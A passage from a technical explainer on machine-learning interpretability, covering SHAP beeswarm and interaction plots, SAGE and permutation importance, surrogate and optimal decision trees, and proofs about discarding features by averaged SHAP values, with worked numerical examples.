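In larger models, the order of the features can also change. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are at high risk, and a symptom P raises their predicted probability of dying from 0.50 to 0.73. The other half are at low risk, and a symptom Q raises theirs from 0.01 to 0.07. Each symptom is present in half of each group and has no effect in the other group. P adds about 1 to the log-odds and Q adds about 2, so on a log-odds plot Q has about twice P's mean absolute SHAP value and ranks above it. On a probability plot, P ranks higher, with almost four times Q's mean absolute SHAP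 value. The probability plot is the one a hospital needs to see which symptoms contribute most to predicted deaths, while the log-odds plot is better for finding symptoms that multiply a small risk.

The analyst has to choose the output scale before computing SHAP values because, as Lundberg and colleagues point out, there is no simple way to convert the values exactly after a non-linear transformation of the output. Their interventional version of TreeSHAP can explain probabilities using an approximation. With KernelSHAP, the analyst can query the function that returns probabilities.

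### The mortality plot

Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated the beeswarm plot on a model of mortality risk. Their data cover 14,407 people whom a US health survey examined between 1971 and 1974, and include 79 features such as age, sex, blood pressure and blood test results. Of these people, 4,785 had recorded death dates before 1992. The model consists of 6,765 gradient-boosted trees and predicts the log hazard, the logarithm of a person's relative risk of dying at any given time. The full matrix has more than 1.1 million SHAP values.

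Age is in the top row, with red dots far to the right and blue dots far to the left. Sex is in the second row. Being a man rather than a woman adds about 0.6 to the log hazard, which multiplies the risk by about 1.8, the same effect as being about seven years older. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the spread of dots within each sex to interactions with other features.

Placing a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values next to the beeswarm plot shows what the bar chart leaves out. Blood protein has a short bar, which could mean that it matters a little for everyone or a lot for a few people. In the beeswarm plot, the blood protein row has a thin tail of red dots stretching far to the right, which means that high blood protein greatly raises the predicted risk for a small number of people.

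Many of the other medical measurements have similar tails, always pointing to the right. Lundberg and colleagues explain that there are many ways to die abnormally early but few ways to live abnormally long. This is plausible, and a reader could not have reached it from a ranking. However, the model learned these large effects from few people, so the tails are probably the least certain part of the plot.

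### Two models with the same plot

An exclusive-or model predicts 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes", and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 when only one feature is known, so whichever feature is revealed second gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a SHAP value of −0.25 when the features are the same and +0.25 when they differ. In the SHAP library's documentation, both features get −0.25 in two worked examples, one where both are "yes" and one where both are "no".

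In the beeswarm, half of each feature's red dots are at −0.25 and half are at +0.25, and the blue dots are split the same way. The reader can see that both features matter equally and that something interacts with each of them, but can't work out the rule. The opposite model, which predicts 1 when the features are the same, has the same beeswarm plot even though the two models disagree about every case.

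A feature can also lack an overall direction without interacting with other features. *$\phi$-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a feature can have the largest mean absolute SHAP even when the best straight-line summary of its effect is flat. The paper's example is a model that is a weighted sum of one feature's square and another feature. If the square's weight is positive and large enough, the squared feature ranks first, but its very high and very low values both raise the prediction. The beeswarm shows this pattern clearly, because red and blue dots both lie on the right and the colours in between lie on the left.

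### A large effect with a low rank

Mean absolute SHAP combines the size of a feature's effect with how many cases it applies to. Suppose a feature is present in 1% of cases and adds 2 to the log-odds in each of them. Its average contribution is 0.02, so its SHAP value is 1.98 when it is present and −0.02 when it is absent. The mean absolute SHAP is 0.01 × 1.98 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.04. A feature that moves every prediction by 0.05, half up and half down, ranks higher. But the rare feature multiplies the odds by more than seven when it is present, while the common one never changes the odds by much more than 10%.

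The beeswarm can show the rare effect as a few dots far to the right, but only if the feature has a row and the test set contains such a case. By default, the software shows only the ten highest-ranked features, according to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation. If 1% of cases have the feature, there is a 37% chance that a test set of 100 randomly chosen cases contains none of them. Readers may also overlook the dots when they are there. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against relying on a beeswarm when an important group contains very few patients, because the majority's dots can overshadow theirs.

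A simple remedy is to change the order of the rows. The SHAP library can sort features by their largest absolute SHAP value instead of the mean, which would put the rare feature (1.98) far above the common one (0.05). Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compare the mean with three other statistics:

- The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values.
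- The typical range is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out extreme cases.
- The frequency in the top three is the share of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute SHAP values.

They tried these statistics on a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a mean absolute SHAP of only 0.43 but was in the top three for 34%.

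No single statistic detects every problem. The typical range of the rare feature above is zero because both percentiles fall among the 99% of cases at −0.02. The full range does detect the feature, but a single data-entry error can also produce a large range. Developers use such alternative rankings to look for problems, but comparing several takes time.

Other statistics show the direction of a feature's effect, which a ranking omits. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), which studies models that score AI systems' answers, reports the correlation between each feature's values and its SHAP values alongside the mean absolute SHAP. Kim and colleagues fit a linear formula to the model's predictions using the top-ranked features, then list each coefficient with its uncertainty and report the formula's fidelity. For the invented model, such a formula explains 95% of the variance in the predictions,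 so its coefficients are a good summary. For the exclusive-or model, both coefficients are zero and the formula explains none of the variance, so readers can at least tell from the fidelity that they shouldn't trust the coefficients.

### Showing the interactions

A dependence plot charts a single feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. It shows the shape of the effect, including any thresholds and U-shapes. In the mortality model, the risk associated with systolic blood pressure starts to climb between 120 and 140 mmHg. Among the many people with a reading of 180, its contribution to the log hazard varies from 0.2 to 0.6. Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age, and age accounted for most of this spread. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

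Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, explain where the spread comes from. SHAP has only one number for each feature, so the effect of every interaction is included in the numbers of the features involved. They prove that if a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, interventional SHAP recovers those curves even when the features are correlated. Vertical spread in interventional values therefore proves an interaction. Observational values can scatter merely because features are correlated, and so can values from the version of TreeSHAP that weights branches by training cases, the default in the software of Lundberg and colleagues. Some of the spread in their charts may therefore reflect correlations in the data rather than interactions in the model.

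SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for prediction models, separate the interactions from the rest. For features i and j, they take the amount by which the effect of knowing both differs from the sum of the separate effects, and average it over sets of other known features:

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

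The sum runs over every set S that contains neither feature. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between i and j. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect.

For the long question that needs calculation, S can only be the empty set, and the second bracket is 0.70 − 0.55 − 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.05. Half of this, 0.025, goes to each feature. A's main effect is then 0.225 − 0.025 = 0.20, and B's is 0.125 − 0.025 = 0.10. The main effects and interaction shares have the same magnitudes for the other three kinds of question. Each feature's interaction share is positive when A and B have the same value and negative when they differ. The four piles in each row of the beeswarm therefore become two piles for the main effect, plus a small interaction.

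The exclusive-or model has no main effects. Its interaction value is +0.25 for each feature when the two features differ and −0.25 when they are the same. The signs are reversed in the opposite model, so the two models can be told apart on a chart of interaction values against both features, but not on the beeswarm plot.

In the mortality model, interaction values show that the difference in predicted risk between men and women changes with age and is largest at about 60, which the beeswarm plot did not show. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that heart disease in men may be the reason for this pattern.

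Interaction values take more time to compute and more effort to read. For a tree ensemble, the running time is proportional to that of ordinary TreeSHAP multiplied by the number of features. With 79 features there are 3,081 pairs, and any interaction among three or more features is still divided among the values for pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore define n-Shapley values, which give separate numbers to groups of up to n features. When n equals the number of features, the unexplained spread disappears, but a model with ten features can then need 1,023 numbers for a single prediction. A beeswarm with rows for groups of features is an intermediate option. shapiq's *Beeswarm Plot* draws one for a house-price model, with groups of up to three features and 20 test cases. The model's eight features form 92 such groups, so the analyst again needs a ranking to decide which rows to show.

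### Contribution to accuracy

None of these charts can show whether a feature makes the predictions better or worse, because SHAP values are calculated without using the true outcomes. Permutation importance can show this, because it is the increase in error from the shuffling test described in the first section.

SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, also measures accuracy but divides the credit by Shapley's rule. It keeps the formula for SHAP values and changes the value function:

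v(S) = E[ loss when the model predicts its average ] − E[ loss when the model knows only the features in S ]

The loss measures error, for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A feature's SAGE value is its share of the total reduction in loss, and a negative value means the feature makes the predictions worse.

The invented model shows how different the answers can be. Suppose first that its predictions are exactly right, so the AI system fails 70% of the long questions that need calculation, and its failure rates on the other kinds of question also match the predictions. Knowing only A reduces the expected squared error by 0.04, knowing only B reduces it by 0.01, and knowing both reduces it by 0.0525. A contributes 0.04 if it comes first and 0.0425 if it comes second, an average of about 0.041. Now suppose, as in the first section, that the AI system fails 35%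 of every kind of question.

| Measure | True failure rates | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | as predicted | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 35% for every kind | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SAGE | as predicted | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| SAGE | 35% for every kind | −0.041 | −0.011 |
| Permutation importance | as predicted | 0.085 | 0.025 |
| Permutation importance | 35% for every kind | 0 | 0 |

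The beeswarm is the same in both situations because the model is the same. SAGE values turn negative in the second because always predicting 0.35 would have been more accurate. Permutation importance falls to zero because shuffling a feature cannot make predictions worse when they are unrelated to the outcomes.

Covert and colleagues argue that SAGE is better than permutation importance because it considers every set of features, while permutation importance shuffles only one feature at a time. If two features carry the same information, the model may still do well after losing just one of them. To test this, they trained models on several thousand random sets of features for each of five data sets and checked how well the summed importance of the features in a set correlated with the model's performance. SAGE's correlation was higher on four of the five data sets, but never by more than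 about 0.003. The difference was clearer when they ranked the pixels of handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Permutation importance gave noisy scores, many of them negative in the middle of the image. Their results suggest that permutation importance is often good enough for ordinary tables of data.

Like SHAP, SAGE can use either observational or interventional averages. Covert and colleagues define it with observational averages, but their algorithm uses interventional ones, so in practice the values depend more on how the model works and less on how informative each feature is. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the observational version. Under squared error, the observational values approach a property of the data as the model approaches the best possible predictor.

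Analysts can combine a beeswarm with a measure of accuracy, as *Standard audiogram classification from loudness scaling data* (2025) does for a model that sorts people into standard hearing profiles. A feature with a wide row but little or no permutation importance is worth investigating, because it changes the model's predictions without making them much more accurate.

Lundberg and colleagues monitor a model after release by applying SHAP to the loss of each prediction. SAGE in effect averages these values. Their model predicts how long hospital procedures will take. Partway through a simulated deployment, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but the room feature's contribution to the error changed abruptly. They also found a problem they had not introduced. Knowing that a patient had atrial fibrillation, a heart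 rhythm disorder, at first made the predictions more accurate but later made them less accurate, because new technology and staffing changes had altered how long the treatment took. A beeswarm plot of the model's predictions for the same patients would have looked the same before and after these changes, because the model itself had not changed.

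## Using a single decision tree as the global explanation

A small decision tree can serve as the prediction model itself or as a surrogate for a more complicated one. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) treats these as separate problems, although the trees look the same. An analyst also grows both in the same way, but uses the true outcomes as targets for the prediction model and the complicated model's predictions as targets for the surrogate.

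### Growing and pruning

Finding the best possible tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every data set. Programs such as CART and C4.5 therefore build trees greedily. Starting at the root, the program tries every feature and every threshold and keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups most uniform. It then repeats the search within each group and never changes an earlier split.

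For numerical targets, the most uniform groups are those with the lowest average squared difference between each case's value and its group's mean. For classes, many programs use the Gini index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group's cases in class k. With two classes, the index is 0 when all cases belong to one class and 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

Suppose an analyst trains a surrogate tree on the invented model's four predictions, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. Before any split, the tree's average squared error is the variance of these predictions, 0.0525. Splitting on A (needs calculation) gives groups with means of 0.15 and 0.55 and lowers the error to 0.0125. Splitting on B (long text) lowers it only to 0.0425, so the tree splits on A first. The table shows what happens as the tree grows. The last column shows how often the tree and the model give the same answer when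 any prediction above 0.5 counts as "likely to fail".

| Surrogate tree | Its predictions | Variance reproduced | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.35 | 0% | 75% |
| One split, on A | 0.15, 0.55 | 76% | 75% |
| A, then B for calculation questions only | 0.15, 0.4, 0.7 | 98% | 100% |
| A, then B on both sides | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 100% | 100% |

The one-split tree omits B, although B's mean absolute SHAP is half of A's. In the model, long text doubles the predicted chance of failure for questions that need no calculation, from 0.1 to 0.2. The three-leaf tree looks almost perfect but omits this effect, so its reader would conclude that text length makes no difference for those questions.

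A tree trained on real outcomes eventually starts to fit noise as it grows. The usual remedy is pruning, which means growing a large tree and then cutting off branches that do not improve predictions on held-out cases. A surrogate tree is trained on the model's predictions, which contain less of this noise because the model always gives the same prediction for the same input. With enough cases, further splits bring the surrogate closer to the model, so the main limit on its size is how much a person can read.

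Greedy splitting fails on the exclusive-or model, although a two-level tree would represent it exactly. Such a tree would also distinguish the model from its opposite, which a beeswarm plot cannot do. Greedy splitting misses this tree because splitting on either feature leaves two groups that both average 0.5, so neither first split reduces the error. A program that requires an improvement stops at a single leaf predicting 0.5. One that has to split may choose an irrelevant feature that happens to look useful in the sample.

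### Fidelity and accuracy

For numerical predictions, the usual measure of fidelity is R², the share of variance in the table above. With f for the model, g for the surrogate and f̄ for the model's average prediction, it is

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

where the sums run over the test set. For classes, analysts often report the agreement rate, the share of test cases on which surrogate and model give the same answer.

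An agreement rate means little without a baseline. In the table, a tree with no splits agrees with the model 75% of the time, as often as the tree that splits on A, because the model predicts that most kinds of question will go well. The three-leaf tree agrees with the model perfectly, but that rate hides its errors below the 0.5 threshold. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses the F1 score for tasks with two classes. F1 combines the share of the surrogate's positive answers that match the model with the share of the model's positive answers that the surrogate reproduces, so a surrogate that never gives a positive answer scores zero.

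Neither R² nor agreement involves the true outcomes. If the AI system in the invented example fails on 35% of questions of every kind, the four-leaf surrogate still has perfect fidelity and reproduces all of the model's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues trained one forest on prostate cancer data that scores 0.749 against the true outcomes, while its surrogate tree scores 0.900 against the forest. Their forest for diabetes risk scores only 0.24 against the outcomes, so even a perfect copy of it would predict poorly.

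A surrogate can also be right where the model is wrong. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, trained a tree to copy a neural network that classified DNA sequences. The tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of the test cases but classified 87.6% of them correctly.

Average fidelity does not show where a surrogate disagrees with the model. A surrogate that matches the model on 95% of patients could disagree with it on every patient in a group that makes up the other 5%, so an analyst who cares about a particular group should measure fidelity within it.

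### Generating more cases

Greedy splitting has less data to work with at each level of the tree. If 1,000 training cases divide evenly at every split, only about 31 reach each node after five levels, and the program must choose the next split using only those cases. A surrogate tree does not have this limitation, because the analyst can create new inputs and use the model to label them. Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, does this in four steps.

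1. Replace the outcomes in the training data with the network's answers.
2. Choose the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive there. A leaf with 10% of the cases and 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it before a leaf with 40% of the cases and 90% fidelity, which scores 0.04.
3. Generate extra inputs that pass all the tests on the way to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 cases, and use them all to choose the split.
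4. Leave a node as a leaf if nearly all of its cases almost certainly belong to one class, and stop altogether when the tree has 15 splits.

TREPAN's splits can combine several conditions, as in "at least two of these three symptoms". This keeps the tree short, although each split takes longer to read. On four data sets, the trees' predictions matched those of the neural networks they explained on 86% to 96% of test cases.

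When TREPAN generates an input, it draws each feature separately from that feature's own distribution, so it can produce combinations that never occur in practice. Bastani and colleagues instead fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training data, which preserves some of the relationships between features. They then sample directly from the region that leads to a given node. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards the inputs that don't reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches it, that method has to generate a million inputs to keep 1,000.

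Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one that greedy splitting would build from unlimited data. This does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because the greedy tree can itself be a poor copy of the model. The proof also assumes that no two splits tie for best. This assumption fails for the exclusive-or model, where both features tie at zero improvement and the algorithm stops.

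The choice of inputs can also decide which features appear in the tree. Suppose the test set again includes feature C ("contains numbers"), the copy of A that the model does not use. On real cases, a split on C reproduces the predictions as well as a split on A, so the program may pick either. A tree with C at the root would have perfect fidelity on the test set even though C has no effect on the model's output. If the analyst adds generated cases in which A and C vary separately, the model's output follows only A, so a split on A reproduces the predictions better. This is similar to the choice between observational and interventional SHAP. Adding generated cases has the same drawback as interventional SHAP, which is that the explanation depends on unrealistic inputs.

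### Whether the same tree would come out again

A tree is unstable when two splits near the top are almost equally good. A slightly different sample can reverse their order, which changes every split below. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared them node by node. Even with 20,000 generated cases per split, corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold only 67% of the time. For born-again trees, the figure was 25%.

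Differences between two surrogate trees are therefore weak evidence of differences between two models. Bastani and colleagues also compared trees for forests trained on patients from two healthcare providers and noticed differences in how the providers recorded diagnoses. In this case, the patient records support the finding, since one provider had diagnosed 10% of its patients with impaired fasting glucose and the other only 1%.

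Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, control this instability with a statistical test. At each node, they generate cases by adding noise to real ones and label them with the forest. They then estimate the probability that a fresh batch of generated cases would favour a different split. If this exceeds 10%, they generate more cases and test again. For two competing splits, the number needed is roughly

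n = 2 (zσ / Δ)²

where Δ is the difference between the two Gini scores, σ measures how much the comparison varies from case to case, and z is 1.28 for a 10% risk. If σ is 0.5, a difference of 0.01 requires about 8,200 cases and a difference of 0.001 requires about 820,000.

Their main example is an 88-question screening questionnaire for severe depression. They trained a forest on the answers of 836 patients and built 100 surrogate trees from it, allowing up to a million generated cases per split. All 100 trees had the same splits in the top two levels, and 92 also matched in the top four. A patient following the tree answers at most four questions, and the tree's classification agrees with the forest's about 90% of the time.

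In a follow-up paper, *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) warn that many published surrogate trees may reflect the particular sample used to build them more than the model they are meant to explain. They argue that if the tree replaces the model, an accidental choice between two equally good splits does little harm, because the tree still gives the real reason for each prediction. But if readers want to learn about the original model from the tree, the tree's structure has to be reproducible.

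They also propose a test for when to stop growing a surrogate tree, based on whether the forest's predictions within a leaf vary more than chance differences in its training data would explain. In both of their real data sets, the trees reached the maximum depth of five levels while the test was still detecting real structure, so they left out part of what the forest had learned. Neither study tests whether a forest trained on new patients would lead to a different tree, so a reproducible tree may still reflect chance features of one forest.

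### Searching for the best tree

Greedy algorithms have another weakness, which is that they give no indication of how much better a different tree might be. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced an algorithm called GOSDT that finds the best tree and proves that it is the best. In its simplest form, GOSDT minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

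The analyst chooses λ. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. For the exclusive-or model, a single leaf scores 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51, and the exact tree with four leaves scores 0 + 0.04 = 0.04. GOSDT finds the exact tree because it compares whole trees rather than single splits.

To avoid checking every tree, GOSDT calculates the lowest score that any completion of a partly built tree could reach. If that score is no better than that of the best complete tree found so far, it discards all of those completions at once. When no trees are left to check, the best one found is optimal, but only for the training data and the chosen λ, so the analyst still has to check it on a test set.

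Optimal trees can be much smaller than greedy ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows a data set for which CART produces a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT one with only 9. The best methods at the time could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT by using a gradient-boosted model to estimate where good solutions are.

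Greedy choices reduce accuracy most near the root, and a more recent method, SPLIT, takes advantage of this. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) search all combinations of splits in the top levels, assuming the lower levels will be greedy, and then optimise the lower levels too. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, and the trees were about equally good. Babbar and colleagues also prove that on some data sets greedy trees do barely better than guessing while SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate. In practice the difference is usually smaller. Earlier studies they cite found that optimal trees are one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to ten on some data sets.

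These algorithms can also build surrogates if the analyst supplies the model's classifications instead of the outcomes. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, expect exact algorithms to make trees more useful as surrogates.

Even when a tree is optimal, though, others may score almost as well. Babbar and colleagues also developed a fast way to list these near-optimal trees. For a data set on home-equity loans, they found at least 528 trees within 0.01 of the best score. An analyst who reports only the best tree may be leaving out hundreds of similarly good ones, some of which may use other features. One remedy is to measure each feature's importance across all the good trees.

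### What "model-agnostic" covers

The term applies to methods that need only the model's outputs for chosen inputs. KernelSHAP and surrogate trees both qualify, and TreeSHAP does not.

| Method | What it needs | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | outputs for chosen inputs | the model |
| TreeSHAP | the tests and leaves of every tree | the model |
| Surrogate tree | outputs for chosen or recorded inputs | a stand-in for the model |
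| Tree used as the model | nothing from any other model | itself |

An analyst can fit the simplest surrogate tree to a saved file of inputs and predictions, so it needs even less access to the model than KernelSHAP, which has to run the model on new inputs. Some surrogate methods are only partly model-agnostic. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker's test for choosing splits works with any model, but their stopping rule needs a formula for how much the predictions vary from one training sample to another, and such formulas exist for random forests and few other models.

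TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models, but its values have the same format as KernelSHAP's, so an analyst can compare the beeswarm plot of a forest with that of a neural network if both plots use the same output scale, background data and version of SHAP. A decision tree used as the model explains only its own predictions, so it doesn't allow this kind of comparison between models.

The more important difference, shown in the table's last column, is that a surrogate tree leaves part of the model's prediction unexplained. For a long question that needs calculation, the one-split tree predicts 0.55 and the model predicts 0.70, and nothing in the tree explains the 0.15 difference. SHAP values are calculated from the model itself, and they add up to each of its predictions if the software computes them exactly.

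### Rules and subgroups, or size and spread

The structure of the model partly determines what a reader learns from each explanation. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to its prediction for each of ten independent yes-or-no features that are present, and each is present in half of the cases. A beeswarm plot shows this clearly in ten rows, each with one pile of points on the left and one on the right. A tree would need 1,024 leaves to reproduce the model exactly. A tree with eight leaves reproduces only 30% of the variance, because each of its three levels of splits accounts for just one of the ten features.

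Trees explain some other models better. If a model predicts high risk only for people who are over 50, have high cholesterol and smoke, a tree with four leaves reproduces it exactly and shows the age threshold. A beeswarm plot would split the rule across three rows, and the reader would have to guess how the conditions combine.

Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) combine the two forms in *GLEAMS* by putting a linear formula in each leaf instead of a single number. They argue that trees with constant leaves tend to grow too large to interpret. A tree with linear leaves could represent the ten-feature sum without any splits. It could represent the invented model with one split on A, because the formula on each side can give B a different effect. GLEAMS accepts only continuous features, and in their experiments it became less reliable as the number of features grew.

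Trees and mean absolute SHAP can also rank features differently. In the earlier example, the strong feature present in only 1% of cases ranked slightly below the weak, common one by mean absolute SHAP. A tree grown greedily on squared error would split on the rare feature first, because it accounts for almost 16 times as much of the variance. This holds only if the analyst allows leaves that contain 1% of the cases, which many programs' settings rule out.

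The diabetes tree of Bastani and colleagues shows how useful a subgroup can be. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk, and the others as high risk. A physician suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. The forest had the same pattern, so a clinic that relied on the forest might have withheld preventive care from people who needed it.

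None of the features in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most important by an older importance score. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with high risk among all patients (0.008) but a negative one within the subgroup (−0.098). Bastani and colleagues did not compare the tree with a beeswarm. A beeswarm might have shown some spread in the rows for these features, but one with the usual ten rows would probably have left them out, and even one with all the rows would not have identified the subgroup.

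Hall recommends treating features that appear high up and often in a surrogate tree as important, and features directly above or below one another as ones that may interact. But features can appear below one another without interacting, as they do in any tree for the ten-feature sum. To confirm an interaction, the reader has to compare a feature's effect in different branches. In the exact tree for the invented model, for instance, B adds 0.3 on one side of the root and 0.1 on the other. This comparison can help identify which feature causes the spread in a beeswarm row.

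### The case for using the tree itself

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop both GOSDT and SPLIT, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use a readable model from the start instead of explaining an unreadable one. A surrogate that matched the original model on every input would make that model unnecessary, while any mismatch means that some people get a wrong explanation and have no way of knowing. If the two agree 90% of the time, one person in ten gets an explanation of a decision that the model did not make. Babbar and colleagues point out that when a simple tree is the model, users can see its entire reasoning and look for flaws.

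This argument works well against surrogates. It applies less directly to SHAP, which uses the model's own predictions, but someone who sees only SHAP values still cannot work out what the model would predict for a new case.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Bastani and colleagues say that using one often means giving up accuracy, and Visani and colleagues consider it hard for such models to match the accuracy of others. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, make a similar point about single trees, which tend to fit noise that a forest averages out. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, neural networks were 3 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary C4.5 trees across all four data sets. If a model screens for a serious disease, a gap of that size could matter more to patients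 than a readable explanation.

Rudin disputes that such a loss is inevitable, particularly for tables of data with meaningful features, and Craven and Shavlik's results partly support her. Their TREPAN trees averaged only 9 to 12 splits, yet came within 3 percentage points of the networks' accuracy on every data set. On heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8% and the C4.5 tree 71.0%. A small and fairly accurate tree therefore existed in each case, but the standard algorithm, C4.5, did not find it. The comparison is not entirely fair, since TREPAN's splits can combine several conditions, but it suggests that the training method caused much of the gap.

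The accuracy gap between a good small tree and a complicated model varies by task, and an analyst can measure it by training both and comparing them. Someone auditing another company's model can't choose the tree instead, because they need to understand the model already in use. An analyst who can choose may still find it worthwhile to train the complicated model to help find a tree, then discard it once the tree is accurate enough. TREPAN learned its trees from a neural network, and the faster version of GOSDT takes its guesses from a boosted ensemble.

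## What has been proved about averaged SHAP values

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a model can use a feature whose mean absolute SHAP value is near zero. In the paper's example, a feature that the model clearly uses has an interventional SHAP value of zero for every case in the data. Analysts usually conclude that the model ignores a feature with a value near zero at the bottom of a beeswarm plot, but this example shows that they can be wrong.

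The example has two features, and the cases form a ring when plotted. Two cases on opposite sides of the ring can have the same value of Feature 2 but different predictions, so the model must be using Feature 1. Yet Feature 1's SHAP value is zero for every case, so a beeswarm plot would show all its dots at zero.

Four points arranged in a ring are enough to check the effect by hand. In this example, features P and Q can each be low, medium or high, but only four combinations occur, all equally often. The predictions in brackets are for combinations that never occur.

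| | Q low | Q medium | Q high |
|---|---|---|---|
| P low | (0.8) | 0.4 | (0.8) |
| P medium | 0.5 | (0.5) | 0.5 |
| P high | (0.2) | 0.6 | (0.2) |

On real cases, P alone determines the prediction, which is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. For the case with low P and medium Q, SHAP starts from the average prediction of 0.5. Setting P first raises the average to 0.6, because interventional SHAP draws Q from all the data and so includes the two bracketed values of 0.8. If Q is set first, the average stays at 0.5, and setting P then lowers it to 0.4. P adds 0.1 in one order and −0.1 in the other, so its SHAP value is zero. The signs reverse when P is high, and P adds nothing in either order when it is medium.

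SHAP assigns all the credit to Q instead, with values of −0.1 and 0.1 for the two cases where Q is medium. A beeswarm plot would therefore rank Q first and show P as unused, although P is the only feature needed on real cases.

The bracketed predictions cause this. Observational SHAP leaves them out, and in this example its values are −0.1 and 0.1 for P and zero for Q. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proofs cover only interventional SHAP.

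An exact cancellation like this is unlikely to happen by accident. A partial one, which makes a feature look less important than it is, requires much less of a coincidence, but the proof does not show how often either occurs in practice. Someone could also deliberately build a model with misleading attributions.

### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a remedy that uses what they call the extended distribution, in which each feature takes the same values with the same frequencies as before, but independently of the other features. For P and Q, it contains all nine combinations of values. The four real combinations make up half of it, the four corners a quarter, and the centre a quarter.

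They prove in Theorem 6 that a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point of the extended distribution if and only if the model's output does not depend on that feature at any of those points. The real cases are among these points, so a feature whose SHAP values are all zero is unnecessary for them too.

The proof splits the Shapley formula into two parts, one with average predictions when the feature is known and the other with average predictions when it is unknown. The second part cannot depend on the feature's value. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two parts are equal, so the first part cannot depend on the feature's value either. The hard step is to show that the model can be reconstructed from the first part without using the feature. This argument fails for the ring because the two parts are equal only at the real cases, while the averages also include predictions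 at other points.

Real SHAP values are rarely exactly zero, so Theorem 11 deals with small ones. It applies to a model f whose predictions lie between 0 and 1, and both the background data and the explained cases must come from the extended distribution. If the feature's mean absolute SHAP is at most ε, then there is a function g that does not use the feature and satisfies

average of (f(x) − g(x))² < d² × ε

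where d is the number of features and the average is over the extended distribution. In the four-point example, P's SHAP values are ±0.2 in the corners and zero elsewhere, so its mean absolute SHAP rises from 0 to 0.05. The theorem then guarantees an error below 0.2. The best function without P always predicts 0.5, and its actual error is 0.025.

The factor d² makes the guarantee weak for models with many features. With 19 features, d² is 361. Always predicting 0.5 has an error of at most 0.25, so the theorem is informative only if the mean absolute SHAP value is below about 0.0007. The proof also yields a stronger bound, d² times the mean *squared* SHAP value. If all of a feature's SHAP values are 0.01 in size, this bound is 0.036, while the published bound is 3.61, which is too large to be useful. An analyst who wants to drop features would therefore do better to average the squared SHAP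 values.

Theorem 12 extends the guarantee to KernelSHAP, the estimator that works from model queries. The procedure is short:

1. Put the data in a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature.
2. Shuffle every column separately, so that each row combines values from different cases.
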